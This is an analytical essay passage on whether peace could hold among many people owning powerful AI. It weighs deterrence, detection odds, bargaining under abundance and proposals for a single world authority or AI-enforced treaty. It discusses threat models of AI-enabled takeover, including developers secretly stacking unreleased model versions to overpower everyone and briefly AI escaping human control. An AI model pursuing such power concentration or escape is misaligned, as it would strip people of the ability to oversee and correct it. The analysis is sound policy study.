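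Another exception is that a small group with simple, explicit aims may coordinate better than a large group whose members have to argue about what they want. People also care about things other than influence. If the AI starts with 1 per cent of resources and spends all of it on gaining influence, while humans spend only a tenth of their 99 per cent, the AI ends up with about 9 per cent of the influence. A person who lived in a hut and invested everything would gain on their neighbours in the same way. Christiano suggests that the majority could win this back by taxing savers, but the thousand would first need someone able to collect the tax.

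The remaining exceptions are the most serious ones for peace, because they involve destruction or the threat of it:

- Humans need food, air and a working body. An opponent without those needs can threaten them with a plague, and they cannot make the same threat in return.
- Someone can change what people want instead of killing them. People can avoid manipulation by cutting off almost all contact with others, but few would accept that.
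- Someone who does not mind risking the end of the world can use dangerous technologies that careful people avoid.
- A minority can threaten to destroy everything unless it gets a larger share.

Suppose ten of the thousand own 1 per cent of everything and threaten to destroy it all unless they get half. The other 990 could build the same weapon, but they would be threatening to destroy their own 99 per cent along with the ten's 1 per cent. If the 990 give in, they keep 50 per cent. If they refuse, they keep 99 per cent if the ten are bluffing and nothing if they are not. Giving in therefore leaves the 990 with more on average if the chance that the ten would carry out the threat is above 49.5 per cent, but it may encourage another ten to make the same threat. Christiano has no firm view on how serious this problem is but can imagine that it is a big one.

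Someone who wants only destruction makes no demands, so others have nothing to bargain over and gain nothing by copying them. If a neighbour releases a plague, releasing another helps nobody. Christiano adds, however, that a large majority doesn't have to rely on copying, because it can stop a minority from doing something bad.

### When an attack does not pay

People can stop or punish an attack only if they notice it. Attackers seem to have the easier job. After the IRA failed to kill Margaret Thatcher with a bomb in Brighton in 1984, it announced that it had to be lucky only once, while its targets would have to be lucky always. Some security specialists speak instead of an "attacker's dilemma", because a large attack takes many steps and the defenders may need to notice only one. If an attack has ten steps and each carries a 5 per cent chance of discovery, the overall chance of discovery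 is about 40 per cent.

The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell work with a similar idea, the "covert" adversary, who is willing to cheat but does not want to get caught. Let *G* be what the attacker gains if nobody detects the attack, *F* the penalty if somebody does, and *d* the chance of detection. If a detected attacker gains nothing and always pays the penalty, an attack pays only if

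(1 − *d*)*G* > *dF*

or, rearranged, if *d* is less than *G*/(*G* + *F*).

Suppose Ben could secretly seize equipment worth 100, but the others would confiscate property worth 400 if they caught him. With a 30 per cent chance of being caught, his expected gain is 0.7 × 100 = 70 and his expected loss is 0.3 × 400 = 120. He would be 50 worse off on average, so he leaves the equipment alone.

If he moves half of his property to a place where nobody can reach it, the penalty falls to 200 and his expected loss to 60, so the theft brings him 10 on average. If he moves everything, he has nothing to lose by trying. The chance of detection is 30 per cent in all three cases, but detection deters him only if he can then be punished.

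| Ben's plan | Gain | Penalty | Chance of detection needed to deter him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, with all his property in reach | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| Theft, with half of it out of reach | 100 | 200 | 33% |
| Theft, with all of it out of reach | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Taking control of everyone | 10,000 | 400 | 96% |

The last row is the most worrying because penalties have an upper limit. The others cannot take more than Ben's life and everything he owns, but the gain from ruling everyone may be enormous to him. A society that deters theft very well could therefore fail to deter conquest. It could also fail to deter a person who does not care about the penalty.

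Detection helps against conquest or mass murder only if it comes in time. If the attack has already killed or disarmed the people who would have punished it, *F* is zero, even if every survivor knows who did it.

Having more people helps here, although in the waiting game each extra player made a first strike more tempting. If each of Ben's 999 neighbours has a one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing his preparations, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them will. With only eight neighbours, the chance is 0.8 per cent. These figures assume that the neighbours notice things independently. If most of them use AIs from the same two or three companies, the AIs may well miss the same things.

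Zuckerberg's proposal makes detection harder in one respect, because Meta promises a fully private mode in which even the company cannot see what a person's agent is doing. Zuckerberg also wants AI companies to help the police identify people who misuse their systems, which would be difficult if the misuse took place in private mode. The police might still notice purchases of equipment or dangerous materials, and Zuckerberg wants governments to control the production and distribution of harmful materials. Such monitoring and controls would help against bombs and germs, but much less against a software-only attack.

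### Equal power or stronger defenders

Zuckerberg relies on unequal power to deal with terrorism and crime. He writes that the defenders "must always have a greater balance of power and resources" than the people they keep in check. Police and armies already have more weapons than citizens, and he expects them to have more computing power too, so they could get much more intelligence out of the same models. In some cases they would also have more advanced models. He wants AI companies to give the government unfinished versions of new models, so it can secure important systems before the public gets access.

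This resembles a modern state with better tools more than the society of a thousand. It could still be a balance of power if the defenders are stronger than any likely gang but weaker than the rest of the public combined. For example, if the largest likely gang had 1 per cent of all power, defenders with 5 per cent could beat it, and everyone else together could still beat the defenders.

The arrangement requires that power adds up, so that five units of power reliably beat one. If one unit can destroy a city, the defenders also have to find its owner in time. The citizens would have to act together against the defenders if the defenders turned on them.

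Ordinary owners would not have equal power either. Everyone would get a free version of Meta's AI, but people could pay for more computing power at a price set by auction. Two people with the same model could therefore have very unequal power, for the same reason that Zuckerberg expects the police to outmatch criminals.

Zuckerberg also describes how this balance could fail. An AI that improves itself might learn to get a hundred times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of electricity. The owner of just 1 per cent of the world's computing power would then have more effective computing power than everyone else combined (100 units against 99). He hopes that several companies will reach this point at about the same time. He also wants Meta and others to build so much capacity that they can keep up in self-improvement while devoting most of their computing power to people's own goals.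 But even if these companies had most of the world's computers, their users would have most of the intelligence only if the companies also had similar improvements and shared them.

Altman, too, would put an authority above the developers. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese article about the staff meeting that The Information reported on, says he favours an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Companies could continue their research but would have to accept inspections and safety rules once a model passed a certain level of ability. He also told employees that OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while waiting for everyone to agree.

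### Releasing AI one step at a time

Even if a world of widely shared artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be safe, somebody has to build the first ASI and then choose to share it. Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, proposes a way to reduce the risk that the developer keeps it. Everyone first gets a personal AI that is clever but not superintelligent. The leading developer then makes a slightly better one, with an improvement so small that the new AI could not defeat all the old ones combined. Everyone gets the new AI, and the cycle repeats. A developer who kept the new version would risk a conflict with the rest of the world that it could not win.

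The improvement needed depends on how much power the developer already has. If the developer holds a share *s* of all power and the new AI multiplies that by *k*, the developer can beat the rest once *ks* is greater than 1 − *s*. A developer with 10 per cent of all power needs an AI more than nine times as powerful as the old one, while a developer with 25 per cent needs one more than three times as powerful. These figures apply only if the rest all resist together. If only a third of them do, the developer with 10 per cent can win with an AI just over three times as powerful.

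Small steps are not safe if the developer can take several of them in secret. Suppose each new version doubles the developer's power, and it starts with 10 per cent of the total. Three unreleased versions would multiply its power by eight, which is not quite enough to beat everyone else combined, but a fourth would bring the multiple to sixteen, which is more than enough. Inspectors would therefore have to know what the company has built as well as what it has released.

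Dickens gives the scheme a "maybe" 1 to 10 per cent chance, and that estimate covers only the problem of a builder who refuses to share. If attack is easier than defence, some people could use their personal AIs to cause a catastrophe, and Dickens doubts that gradual release would help with that. Dickens would prefer an international treaty to pause development of the most advanced AI. Slow and even progress would also need a treaty, along with monitoring of AI chips and a way to shut down the data centres of anyone who broke the rules, so Dickens sees no reason to think the scheme is easier than a pause.

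Dickens has two further objections. Many superintelligences with different goals could cause tremendous suffering through war and revenge, or by threatening torture and carrying out the threats. Personal AIs would also protect only those who have them, and most sentient beings are animals, such as factory-farmed chickens, that would not have one.

Naam said that to give up his preference for many AIs, he would have to believe that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". That is a reasonable test for the danger that AI escapes human control, but it leaves out the danger that an owner gives a harmful order. In the society of a thousand, every AI obeys its owner, so none would be a threat by itself, but any could still carry out a murderous order. The evidence that matters there is how often the neighbours would stop such an order in time.

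## The view that abundance removes the reasons to fight

A person who could attack successfully still needs a reason to do it. People who hope abundance will keep the peace think the very rich could get almost anything they could gain by fighting more safely by agreement. Their argument starts from the fact that war is wasteful for the poor too.

### Why a deal usually beats a war

Two sides that go to war could have agreed beforehand on whatever division of land or goods the war ends in, and kept what the fighting destroyed. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats this as the central puzzle about war and sets it out in a short model.

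Suppose Anna and Ben dispute an island worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, Anna wins the island with probability *p*. Fighting reduces Anna's payoff by *a* and Ben's by *b*, so war is worth *p* − *a* to Anna and 1 − *p* − *b* to Ben. Anna prefers a deal to war if it gives her more than *p* − *a* of the island, and Ben prefers one if it gives her less than *p* + *b*, so both prefer any split between those two points to war.

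If Anna has a 70 per cent chance of winning, and the damage from a war would equal 0.10 of the island for her and 0.15 for Ben, war is worth 0.60 to her and 0.15 to him. Any deal that gives Anna between 0.60 and 0.85 of the island is better for both. This range is 0.25 wide, the sum of their losses, however strong Anna is. Being stronger gets her a larger share but doesn't give either of them a reason to fight.

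Fearon measures the costs of war relative to what the sides could win. If Anna and Ben care little about the island, *a* and *b* are large even when few people would die. Abundance could therefore make peace easier by making the prize matter less, even if war became no more destructive.

The model doesn't imply that people will find the deal. If Anna puts her chance of winning at 70 per cent and Ben puts his at 60, she wants at least 0.60 of the island and he wants at least 0.45, which adds up to more than the whole. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate. A deal can also fail because of the commitment problem.

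Bargaining also requires two sides that can hurt each other. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to conflict between people and AI systems of roughly human-level power, and notes that such models stop being useful when one side is vastly stronger. The stronger side then has little reason to negotiate. In the model, as *p* approaches 1 and *a* approaches zero, the least that Anna will accept approaches the whole island.

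### Drexler's argument from growth

In his talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that very fast growth would make a fair deal much more attractive than grabbing resources. He starts with two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources. The title comes from the economists' term "Pareto-preferred", which describes a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

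Suppose two parties each have half a unit of resources. If the total grows by 50 per cent and one party takes 90 per cent of the new total, the other ends up with 0.15 units, less than a third of what it had. If the total grows a thousandfold, even a party with only 10 per cent gets 100 units, 200 times what it had. In that case, both parties have far more to gain from achieving the growth than from increasing their share. Drexler writes that "greed brings risk", since a party that tries to take nearly everything will provoke resistance and may lose what it could have had safely.

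The argument assumes that extra resources matter less to people who already have a lot. Drexler (2024), in the essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (also the title of the talk), models value as the logarithm of wealth, so every doubling of wealth adds the same value. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is then worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

Drexler (2025), in *Coercive Cooperation*, applies the idea to great powers in an AI arms race. In his illustration, each side gets 95 if both settle for secure defences, a side that achieves domination gets 100, and the side it dominates gets −100. With these numbers, gambling on domination is better than settling only if the chance of winning is above 97.5 per cent.

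### What the gamble requires

A worked example shows the effect of scale. Let value be the base-10 logarithm of a person's resources. Anna and Ben can divide a total of *R* units evenly or fight over it. The winner gets everything, and the loser is left with one unit, which is enough for a bare living and has a value of zero. If *q* is Anna's chance of winning, fighting is worth *q* × log *R* to her and the even split is worth log(*R*/2), so she should fight only if *q* is above log(*R*/2) / log *R*.

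| Units at stake | Chance of winning needed, logarithmic value | Chance needed, value in direct proportion | Smallest share that beats a fight at even odds, logarithmic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 50% | 32% |
| 2,000 | 91% | 50% | 2.2% |
| 2 billion | 97% | 50% | 0.002% |

These figures leave out the costs of war, so the reluctance to fight comes entirely from the risk. This agrees with Fearon's point that when people dislike gambling with what they have, a range of acceptable deals exists even without those costs.

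Abundance also makes peace less sensitive to overconfidence. Suppose Anna and Ben each believe they have a 70 per cent chance of winning. With 10 units at stake, each demands slightly more than 5, so they can't agree. With 2,000 units at stake, each would accept about 205 rather than fight, so they could still make a deal, with almost 1,600 units left to bargain over.

But the deal need not be fair. If Anna really does have a 95 per cent chance of winning the 2,000 units, Ben would rather accept 2 units than fight. Abundance may keep the peace between them while leaving Anna with nearly everything.

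The high thresholds also depend on the loser falling to one unit, however much there was to begin with. If the loser instead always keeps 1 per cent of the total, the chance of winning needed to make fighting worthwhile is about 85 per cent at every scale, so further growth adds nothing to the deterrent. In a very rich society, a conqueror could easily leave the losers comfortable, which would make losing less frightening and fighting a little more tempting.

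Abundance does even less to prevent smaller quarrels. If Anna and Ben each own 1,000 units and dispute another 20, Anna needs only a 50.2 per cent chance of winning for a fight to be worthwhile, because neither has much to lose. The damage a fight would do may still deter them, but their wealth hardly does. Drexler's argument therefore explains why rich people would avoid a war for everything much better than it explains why they would stop raiding each other.

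Drexler says that the argument works only if people face what is in effect one large decision and judge it from their present position. He points out that a person earning $100,000 a year cares far more about reaching $200,000 than about whether a windfall is $100 million or $200 million. But someone who already has $100 million may care a good deal about doubling it. The argument is strongest for people who are about to become rich together and can still ruin their chances. The thousand already have their machines and would face a long series of decisions as rich people.

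People who want nothing from their neighbours may still fear them. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler writes that "radical abundance addresses motivation; it doesn't address security", and he looks to strong defences and inspections for security. In the waiting game, if the reward for peace rises from 10 to 100 while a first strike still brings 4, the largest group in which waiting is the better choice grows from 92 people to 321, still well short of a thousand. If the striker also enjoys the new wealth, so that both rewards rise tenfold, the limit stays at 92.

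### People who always want more

The table's third column describes someone for whom twice as much is always twice as good. If the fighting itself used up no resources, such a person would gamble at any odds better than even, whether the prize was 10 units or 2 billion.

The costs of war raise the threshold, but growth can weaken this deterrent. If a war costs Anna 2 units, she needs a 70 per cent chance of winning when 10 units are at stake, but only 50.1 per cent when 2,000 are. Abundance has made war more attractive to Anna by increasing the prize without increasing the cost.

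Wants like these are not especially strange. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill mention people who might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, want ever more copies of themselves, or collect galaxies. They also argue that such wants matter more as people get richer, because people who have enough food, comfort and safety put further resources towards whatever they still want. Existing fortunes give a little evidence that wants don't run out quickly. Billionaires own about 16 trillion dollars, which would bring in 800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away about 50 billion a year.

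A small wish of this kind can be enough to undo the effect of abundance. Suppose Anna's value is the logarithm of her resources plus one thousandth of the resources themselves, and losing is still worth zero. With 10 units at stake, she needs a 70 per cent chance of winning, just as before. At 100 units she is more cautious and needs 83 per cent, but the figure then falls to 75 per cent at 2,000 units and 50 per cent at 2 billion.

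People with unlimited wants may also end up owning most of what there is. According to Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, they are likely to accept risky ventures with high rewards, such as claims to distant parts of space that somebody else may already occupy, while more easily satisfied people sell such claims for something nearby that they are sure to get.

One of Drexler's two replies is that a war might destroy most of what the sides are fighting over. This is a good reply even to someone with unlimited wants, because the loss grows with the prize. If war would destroy a fifth of everything, Anna needs a 62.5 per cent chance of winning to do as well as she would from an equal split, however much there is to divide. If it would destroy half, she needs to be certain of winning. The protection depends on the weapons, since a quick and precise attack might destroy very little.

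The other reply, in the *Framework* essay, is that advanced AI need not have unlimited goals. Drexler thinks whether it does depends on how people design the systems and what tasks they set. That may be right about machines, but the machines in the society of a thousand have no goals of their own. The unlimited goals would belong to their owners, and nobody designed those.

### Rank

Growth cannot give everyone a positional good such as the tallest tower. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future in which people want more galaxy-sized works of art than their rivals have.

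Research on income suggests that people care a good deal about rank. In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people at Harvard's school of public health whether they would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half chose the lower income that put them ahead of others. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin argued that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole had not become happier as the country grew richer, which makes sense if people compare themselves with each other. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed this in 2008. They found that people in richer countries were clearly more satisfied, and they found no income level at which the benefit stopped.

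So absolute wealth probably matters as well as rank, and none of this research tested whether people would fight to get ahead. Most people who envy a neighbour's house do nothing about it, but they also live under laws that would punish them for damaging it.

Drexler answers that growth can make everyone richer without changing their rank. Billionaires would stay on top and build starships, and the poorest people would "only have orbital spacecraft". This should reassure people who fear losing their place, but it offers less to those who resent being at the bottom. In the later essay, Drexler says only that a vast increase in resources can reduce the problem "to some degree", and concedes that the wish for power over others "remains problematic".

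He also thinks peace is more likely because some wants can be fully satisfied. But when people compete over rank, satisfying their other wants may make peace less likely. Anna can persuade Ben to let her have the tallest tower if she has something else he wants, but if he already has everything else he wants, she has nothing to offer him in exchange.

### One moral order for everyone

People can divide an island, but it is harder to see how they could divide a question such as which religion the whole world should follow. If neither side will accept anything less than its own answer everywhere, there may be no split within Fearon's range.

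Fearon doubts that many disputes are over things that truly can't be divided. The sides can add money or concessions on another issue, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska. They can also take turns or draw lots, and Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts and avoid a war. The immediate dispute behind the Franco-Prussian War was over which prince should take the Spanish throne. The two candidates could in principle have alternated, but Fearon suspects that no one thought of this, and it would have broken too many conventions to work. He concludes that domestic politics, rather than the thing under dispute, is usually the obstacle.

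Both sides can prefer a lottery to war even when no compromise is possible. Suppose Anna and Ben each want their own religion to rule the world, which each values at 1. A war would give each an even chance of winning, but each would lose 0.2 from the fighting. The war is then worth 0.3 to each of them, and a coin toss is worth 0.5. But the loser of the toss can still start the war, and Powell (2006) argues for this reason that indivisible stakes should count as a commitment problem. It is also hard to imagine a sincere believer agreeing to let a coin toss decide which religion rules.

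Drexler favours many different policies that can exist side by side, rather than one pattern imposed on the world. Abundance would help, because people who can't stand each other could live very far apart. But abundance doesn't help someone who objects to what others do wherever they do it, such as a person who thinks that eating meat is murder even in another galaxy.

Such people may still be able to trade. Ord's *Moral Trade* defines moral trade as an exchange that leaves people with different moral views each thinking that the world is better, or that they have better met their own obligations. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about litter. If he starts recycling and she stops littering, both are pleased. Fearon mentions abortion as a possibly indivisible issue, though he doesn't find the example wholly convincing.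 Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, argues that even opponents and defenders of abortion rights could exchange commitments that both sides would welcome.

People who want different things from the universe could gain a great deal from compromise. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a majority with ordinary moral views and a minority who want as much total happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and each would get nearly everything it hoped for. In other cases the two sides could share the same resources. People who care only about bliss and people who care mostly about wisdom might build a society that is both blissful and wise. If each side thought the result 70 per cent as good as its own ideal, both would prefer it to a war that each had an even chance of winning.

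Trade achieves much less between people who each want as much as possible of one particular thing. If Annie and Bob both care about worship but have different gods, no single act of worship will satisfy them both. Moorhouse and MacAskill think each might gain more from a deal with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment. Forethought calculates that when two people want unlimited amounts of different things, trade can at most double what each gets, because even a perfect compromise only lets each use the other's half as well.

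People can gain much more if many of them share a secondary goal. In Forethought's example, each of a million people owns a galaxy and would most like to fill it with copies of themselves. They also all value creating flourishing civilisations, but only a thousandth as much per galaxy. If they all switch to the shared goal, each gets a million galaxies worth a thousandth as much apiece, a thousandfold gain. With only a thousand people, each would just break even.

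Each person would do even better if the others switched and they did not. Governments usually solve this problem by taxing everyone, but the thousand have no government. Forethought had hoped that voluntary contracts could replace taxes but found the problem surprisingly hard to avoid. Moral differences also make extortion possible, since anyone who knows what a neighbour cares about most can threaten it.

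### Enjoying an enemy's defeat

All these deals depend on people losing something by fighting. Fearon makes an exception for those who enjoy fighting for its own sake. Suppose Anna would enjoy beating Ben so much that, on top of her expected share of the island, war would bring her a gain worth 0.20 instead of a loss of 0.10. She would then refuse any deal that gave her less than 0.90 of the island. Ben would still refuse to give up more than 0.85, so no peaceful split would suit them both.

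Drexler admits in a footnote that his payoffs may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" and the recovery of sacred land. If one side valued victory at 300 instead of 100, it would gamble on domination once its chance of winning reached just under 49 per cent, instead of 97.5 per cent.

His answer, perhaps not entirely serious, is that each side can enjoy ruining the other's supposed plan for world domination while carrying out its own advertised plan for peace and prosperity. That could satisfy a government that mainly wants to tell its people it didn't lose. But someone who wants to see a particular enemy humiliated would get nothing from it, even if both of them became a thousand times richer.

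## The view that only a single final authority can keep the peace

Wealth won't restrain someone who would rather see an enemy humiliated than live well, and deterrence won't restrain someone who expects to win. A final authority with enough force could stop them both without changing what they want, and people who hold this view think nothing else will work for long.

### From the atomic bomb to superintelligence

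The philosopher Bertrand Russell had wanted a world government since around the end of the First World War. Within days of the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, he called for an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs. In a 1950 essay, he forecast that, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", the century would end in one of three ways: human extinction, barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or a single world government with a monopoly on all major weapons.

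Within a country, Russell preferred to risk too little authority rather than too much. He made an exception for relations between states, where he thought only a strong government could make peace secure. In a society where each person is as dangerous as a state, that exception would also apply to relations between individuals.

Bostrom's idea of a singleton is broader than Russell's world government. A singleton must be able to prevent threats to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxes and the allocation of land. Bostrom thinks civilisation originating on Earth will more likely than not form one eventually. He points out that people have already moved from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nations. He also argues that better surveillance and reliable lie detection would make a singleton easier to create, though cryptography might make some kinds harder.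 A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach, so the thousand could escape such a government by moving far enough away.

David Matolcsi, who works at the European AI Office but writes in a personal capacity, argued for a similar conclusion in 2026 by considering the alternative. Hostile powers would have to keep pointing missiles at each other forever while building ever better AI and taking their weapons into space. Either nobody could ever gain a big enough lead to disarm the others, or everyone who did would have to decide not to use it. Matolcsi does not call this impossible, but considers it much less likely than military power ending up in one place, probably within the lifetime of people now alive.

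Strong defences might let several powers coexist, but Matolcsi doubts that people would accept what the defences require. When Matolcsi asked a prominent AI safety researcher about biological weapons, the researcher first suggested comfortable bunkers and then injecting everyone with nanobots. If voters heard that they needed the injections because Eritrea had a weapons programme, they would ask why nobody was stopping Eritrea.

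Matolcsi's argument depends on how soon rivalry ends and whether it returns, not only on whether it ends some day. Suppose that in any given year there is a 2 per cent chance that one power becomes supreme. The rivalry then has a 36 per cent chance of lasting fifty years and a 13 per cent chance of lasting a hundred. If supremacy is permanent, the rivalry will eventually end for good. But if a supreme power has a 4 per cent chance of falling apart in any given year, the world will have several powers about two thirds of the time. Bostrom thinks that surveillance and mind control could make a singleton permanent. Past empires fell, but they had neither, so their history is weak evidence about whether he is right.

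### Four forms of authority

People who want a final authority have very different things in mind:

| Form | Who holds force | What the rest keep | How they could correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquering state | The victor | Whatever the victor allows | Revolt, or the victor's own politics |
| World monopoly on force | One world body | Their laws, wealth and customs, but no major weapons | Elections and courts, if the body obeys them |
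| Treaty enforced by AI | An AI that all the parties trust | Everything the treaty doesn't ban | A clause that lets the parties end or change the treaty |
| Mutual restraint | The members, each checked by the others | Most of their independence and some weapons | Changing the rules by agreement |

Russell at one time hoped that the United States, while it alone had the bomb, could use the threat of conquest to make the Soviet Union accept a world government. Perkins (1994) distinguishes an unconditional call for war against the Soviets from a call for war only if they refused certain terms. Russell's call was conditional. If the Soviets had refused, his plan would have led either to the war he feared or to an empty threat. The opportunity ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

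Matolcsi finds conquest frightening but hopes that a victor would at least let the losers keep their sovereignty, as the United States did with Japan after the Second World War. But voters and a powerful rival abroad gave the American government reasons for restraint, whereas a final victor would have no rival and might have no voters.

An authority with a world monopoly on force could leave most other matters alone. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent singleton that people would barely notice in their daily lives. The thousand could keep their machines, wealth and religions, and lose only the ability to make a plague. But a machine that can cure any disease can probably also create one. The authority would have to restrict what every machine can do or watch what every owner asks of it, so even an authority with a narrow job would need access to every machine.

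Plans for a treaty between the great powers are meant to avoid putting one of them in charge. In Plan A, the scenario set out in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. *Introducing Plan A* describes the main element as a joint system of AI regulation with China. The parties, which still have their own armies at that stage, also enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which cheating would lead to the loss of their data centres.

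Matolcsi thinks that such a treaty would eventually need an enforcer, because some country would otherwise keep its nuclear weapons or build something worse. The great powers would give AIs they all trusted enough military force that no party could remove them. The AIs would prevent invasions and stop anyone from building superintelligence or other terrible weapons until some agreed condition was met. Countries that gave up their arsenals would get guaranteed sovereignty and perhaps a larger share of the world's resources. Matolcsi suggests that if a country refused, bee-sized drones might fly in and cut the wires of its warheads.

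Unlike the thousand people's own machines, an AI of this kind would have to refuse orders from everyone it protected. The condition for releasing it is also hard to write. Suppose the treaty can be changed only by unanimous agreement, and each party independently has a 90 per cent chance of supporting a badly needed change. Nine states would all agree about 39 per cent of the time, but a thousand people practically never would. Majority rule would avoid the deadlock, but it would let six hundred people use the AI against the other four hundred.

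*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous AI advances and leave today's safe AI available. The treaty would not give any AI the power to use force. If it worked, it would keep a society like that of the thousand from coming into existence, at least until people knew how to make it safe.

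The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that people do not have to choose between no government and a ruler. He calls the alternative "negarchy", an arrangement in which the members restrain each other and nobody commands them all. His main historical example is the United States between 1787 and 1861, when the states had their own militias and the federal army was small. That arrangement lasted more than seventy years and ended in a civil war that killed over 600,000 people.

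Something similar might work for AI. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin has suggested splitting an AI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, between several jurisdictions so that no single organisation could easily control the complete set. Followers of Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code would favour each other over outsiders, and once there were enough of them, even people who disliked the code would gain by adopting it. If arrangements like these count as a final authority, the claim that peace requires one becomes easier to defend, but it then differs little from the view that equals can bind themselves.

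All the peaceful forms also have to get started. Creating an authority would require cooperation among people who don't trust each other enough to live without one, and the first to hand over their weapons would be defenseless against the rest.

### Why Russell's forecast failed

The year 2000 arrived without nuclear war, a return to barbarism or a world government. UnHerd (2021) proposed several reasons, including divine providence and the enduring power of conservatism, which would be hard to test. Matolcsi and readers of the 2026 essay had a more useful argument about this outcome.

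Matolcsi does not think Russell's forecast was so bad. By Matolcsi's rough estimate, the chance of a nuclear war or something close to a world government by 2000 was about 50 per cent, so the world may have been lucky. Russell also could not have known that military technology would advance so slowly. Hydrogen bombs were still the most powerful weapons in 2000, and nobody had built a reliable defence against long-range missiles. Matolcsi expects something like Russell's forecast to come true later than Russell thought, because AI will probably speed progress up again.

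One critic answered that Russell's forecast did not depend on new technology. Russell had written that if things drifted, there would be an atomic war once the Soviet Union had a considerable store of bombs. The Soviets built a huge store, but the war did not come. The critic credited the weapons, which were hard to defend against, and cooperation that Russell had not expected, such as the treaty limiting missile defences.

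The dates support the critic, because economists usually date the slowdown in technological progress from the 1970s, and the peace had already held through the 1950s and 1960s, when both sides acquired hydrogen bombs, long-range missiles and submarines that could launch them. Matolcsi replied that politicians at first spoke of nuclear war as winnable, and stopped once they understood that neither side would survive it. Matolcsi thought this remained true because no one found a defence. That makes the two explanations quite similar, and both imply that a new weapon or shield that made nuclear war winnable would be very dangerous.

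A failed forecast is still evidence against the view behind it. Suppose someone in 1950 gave equal odds to Russell's view, taken as a 90 per cent chance of one of his three outcomes, and to a milder view that put the chance at 50 per cent. After none of the three happened, that person should give Russell's view only a one-in-six chance of being right. Russell himself had become more hopeful by 1967, when he wrote in *The Last Essay* that most of the powers seemed reluctant to go to war and that there would be room for hope if peace lasted another ten years.

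Another reader thought Russell had been nearly right, because in 2000 the United States had no serious rival and policed much of the world. Matolcsi rejected this defence. Even then, the United States could not safely have used force against China, which had nuclear weapons, and the American lead has since shrunk.

### Whether a single authority only looks natural

Richard Ngo, a researcher who writes about AI and political power, suspects that people expect a single power because central solutions are easier to imagine. A world government with an army and a parliament is much easier to picture than all the customs, trading links, insurance contracts and mutual threats that might keep a thousand people from fighting, even if they would work perfectly well. Another commentator similarly complains that people suggest a world of many powers would be unstable more often than they show it, even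 though states have coexisted for centuries, as have species of plankton.

Someone on the other side replied that the Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 sovereign states at the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, and that about seven now cover the same territory. But the trend depends on the place and period chosen. The United Nations had 51 members when it was founded in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up.

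In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the alternatives to letting AIs take charge of the world and concludes that each involves something worse or would fall apart, except not building superintelligence. Ngo distrusts this kind of evidence, since failing to think of a decentralised solution is weak evidence that none exists. But Ngo's objection doesn't include such a solution, and people about to receive machines that can kill everyone would want to know what it is before relying on it.

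### Capture and permanent mistakes

If one state goes bad today, the damage is limited because its people may emigrate, other states may invade or overtake it, and its citizens can see that life is better elsewhere. Bostrom points out that none of this would help against a bad singleton, because no independent state would exist outside it. Naam's historical evidence against concentrated power is most relevant here.

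Bostrom answers that a singleton could be as varied internally as a liberal democracy, and that a good one might deliberately preserve different societies to protect against its own mistakes. But these societies would need the singleton's permission to exist, and a singleton that had gone bad could withdraw it.

Matolcsi proposes giving the authority as little to do as possible. Once no rival can threaten it, the authority loses its main excuse for racing to build smarter AI, so it should pause AI development for a long time and just keep the peace. That would take far less wisdom than designing a superintelligence whose values might shape the whole future. To keep the pause from lasting for ever, people could set dates in advance, such as a hundred years until the next step in AI and two hundred until the first ship leaves to settle the stars. The ship would go unless 80 per cent of the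 population voted against it.

A reader objected that rulers who cared more about keeping power than about improving the world would make the stagnation permanent. Matolcsi thinks rushing is the greater risk. The objection is still serious, because the dates bind only an authority that chooses to respect them. By the time the first date arrived, everyone who had agreed to it might be dead, and the authority would still have all the weapons.

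### When several groups want to be the trusted one

The writer Scott Alexander would most like every government and company to agree to pause AI development. In case they don't, he wants to keep open a fallback he calls Plan C. As *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) summarises it, the companies that care most about safety would race ahead of the others, then pause together just before AI becomes extremely dangerous. They would use their lead to make one AI safe and release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up.

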